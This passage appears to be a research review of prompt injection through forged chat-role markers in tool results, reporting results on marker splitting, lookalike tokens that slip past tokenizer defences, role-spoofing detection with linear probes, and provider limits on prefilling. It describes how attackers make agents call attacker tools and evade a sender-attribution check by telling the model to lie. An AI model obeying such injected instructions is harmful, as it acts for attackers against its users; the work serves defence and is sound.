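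Yang and colleagues say the guarantee covers only the conversion of text into numbers. It doesn't stop a persuasive instruction in plain language, and it doesn't apply if a service accepts token numbers directly from callers. Nameless tokenization can also interact badly with other defences. They tested it on a model trained with an extra signal marking each token as instruction or data. It cut the success rate of forged user turns from 26.0% to 2.0%, but raised that of forged system turns from 20.6% to 63.2%.

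### The same text with and without real markers

Zhan and colleagues measured how well an attack still works when a defender removes only the markers' reserved token IDs. They used InjecAgent, a benchmark in which a tool result contains an attacker's instruction, and counted an attack as successful if the agent called the attacker's tool. The forged text ended the tool result and opened a system turn containing the instruction.

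They gave each model exactly the same characters in two forms, once with real markers and once with the markers split into ordinary tokens. Splitting also makes the input 7 to 33 tokens longer. As a control, they kept the real markers and split ordinary words elsewhere to add the same number of tokens. They define the identity gap as

Δ = success rate (real markers, extra tokens) − success rate (split markers).

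The extra tokens alone changed the success rate by at most 1.7 percentage points, so they can't account for the large gaps.

The table shows the results for instructions to take a harmful action. In the plain version, role names appear as ordinary words. The last column shows the best result for an attacker who knows about the defence and searches for a way around it.

| Model | Real markers | Split markers | Plain version | Split markers, after search |
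|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 75.3% | 20.4% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 39.7% | 51.6% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 26.2% | 31.1% | 72.6% |

Without a search, splitting the markers removed most of the attack's success on three of the four models. On Qwen3-8B, the split text was nearly as effective as real markers. After splitting, instructions to steal data still succeeded 89.5% of the time on Qwen3-8B, compared with 27.2% to 49.1% on the other three models.

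Identity mattered much more here than in Yang and colleagues' basic test. Both groups tested Llama-3.1-8B, so the difference can't be due only to the choice of models. Identity may matter most when a model has reason to distrust the text, because it comes from a tool or because the system message calls it data. Yang and colleagues' findings on tool results and on the added warning fit this explanation.

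Thinking made split markers more effective against Qwen3-8B. When Zhan and colleagues switched thinking off, success with split markers fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while success with real markers rose slightly. They suggest that a model responds to a real marker immediately, but with a split marker it has to work out from the text that a new turn has begun. Restoring a model's thinking could therefore help attackers who use split markers.

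Another experiment showed that the marker's authority comes from its learned vector. The researchers kept every token in place and replaced only the vectors at the marker positions. On Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate was 96.1% with the vector of a different reserved token and 98.4% with the vector of the most similar ordinary token, but only 58.4% with the average of the vectors for the marker's split pieces.

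This authority seems to come from training on conversations, where real markers appear only at genuine boundaries. In three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, all the instruction-tuned models favoured the attacker's tool more with real markers than with split ones, while none of the base models did, apart from a negligible difference in one case.

It also lets attackers get around the tokenizer. Zhan and colleagues tried 115 to 133 alternative spellings per model on one set of cases, then tested the best one on another set. On Llama, GLM and Seed-OSS, the best spelling replaced each marker with an ordinary token that had a similar vector. Removing the reserved numbers then lowered the success rate by only 1.6 to 12.2 percentage points compared with the attacker's best option against an undefended model. None of these replacements contained a reserved number, so the tokenizer's guarantee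 still held.

The defence also helped agents that carry out longer tasks, but by less. On AgentDojo, which checks whether the agent completed the injected task, the identity gap was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B. The defence had no significant effect on how often agents completed ordinary tasks.

### Detecting lookalike text

Edelman and colleagues studied role spoofing, in which text from a tool is made to look like a message from the user. Their attacks used lookalike markers and imitated the style of a user's request, but contained no real special tokens. To separate the effect of role spoofing from a model's general unwillingness to do a task, they compared how often the model did the task when it was injected with how often it did the same task when the user asked.

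On office tasks from AgentDojo, Claude Opus 5 completed 29.7% of the injected tasks and 28.6% of the user's tasks. GPT-5.4 completed 47.8% of the injected tasks and 49.8% of the user's. Among six commercial models, Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest ratio of injected to user task completion, at 63.1%. These models treated the false messages much like real ones, even though the attacker couldn't write a real marker.

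The test let the attacker insert any characters into the tool result. With AgentDojo's default formatting, which rewrites some characters, the attack still worked on GPT-5.4 but not on Claude Opus 5. It worked on both when the tool returned JSON, another common format, so formatting can help but isn't a dependable defence by itself.

Edelman and colleagues distinguish two kinds of cue that can mislead a model: the style and meaning of the text (content cues) and the markers and role names around it (structural cues). After they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading content, it handled new attacks of that kind very well, but its accuracy against fake markers reached at most 36.2% and didn't improve at all for imitations of Qwen's own markers. Training on fake markers gave no protection against misleading content.

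Experiments with a tiny model suggest why. Training it to ignore misleading content made it rely more on structure, but the model still didn't distinguish real markers from fake ones. The training data contained no fake markers, so the model could score as well by treating them as real as by ignoring them. Safety training has the same problem if it never includes responses that begin with harmful text.

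A defender can look for signs that an imitation has worked, instead of training the model to resist every one. The software running the model has a record of where each message came from. If it can also detect which role the model has assigned to the text, it can flag any mismatch.

The researchers first asked the model who had sent each part of the conversation. Its answers were a reliable guide until the attacker added an instruction to lie about the sender. Gemma-4-31B then attributed almost none of the injected text to the wrong sender, so the check missed nearly every attack.

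Linear probes worked better. They estimate, from the model's internal activity at each token, whether the text came from a tool. The software flags any part of a real tool result that a probe classifies as coming from elsewhere. The best probes were trained on conversations made of random tokens, with no examples of attacks.

These probes separated clean text from successful attacks almost perfectly, including attacks that had got past the direct question. At false-alarm rates between 0% and 1%, they caught more attacks than probes trained on realistic injections. They add very little computation. Edelman and colleagues stress that the probes detect only role spoofing, so an instruction that works without impersonating anyone could get past them. A harder test would let an attacker optimise the text against the probe.

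### What providers let callers write

A provider can also control what callers can put in the model's own turn. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, both models still reject prefilled replies and requests to switch off thinking. With Claude Opus 5, callers could switch thinking off at effort settings up to "high".

Prompting the model not to think has also become less effective. Claude Fable 5.1 usually complied when asked for a direct answer without deliberation, but in Anthropic's tests, such a request didn't stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above.

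Anthropic now ties these models' thinking blocks to an account as well as to a conversation. If a block comes from an unconnected account, Anthropic removes it before the model receives it. Each block carries a signature, which lets the software check where the text came from, something it cannot determine from the text's appearance or position.

Google's interface is more open in that it lets callers include messages in the model's role, according to Google Cloud's *Generate content with the Gemini API*. Applications need such messages to pass on the history of a conversation, and the service may treat each one as finished, so accepting them doesn't necessarily allow prefilling.

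Blocking prefilling protects only the start of the reply. Claude Opus 5 doesn't support prefilling, yet it was vulnerable to false messages inside tool results.

### Which defences work at each level of access

| What the attacker controls | Useful defences | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Text in a message or document | Nameless tokenization, role probes | Lookalikes can pass the tokenizer, and plain instructions can pass both |
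| Requests to a hosted model | Rejecting prefilled replies, checking thinking blocks | Attacks inside ordinary messages |
| A template that others download | Comparing it with the developer's original | An altered template that nobody checks |
| Training data | None of these | A backdoor set off by ordinary text |
| A copy of the weights | None of these | Any change to the template or software |

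Nameless tokenization can't protect against an altered template because it treats every marker in the template as genuine. If someone has added an empty thinking block, the software will convert both tags to their real token IDs, and the model may skip its thinking.

Someone who runs the weights can also restore the original tokenizer and remove the probes. The only defences left are then those trained into the model, such as thinking recovery alignment and training on harmful openings.
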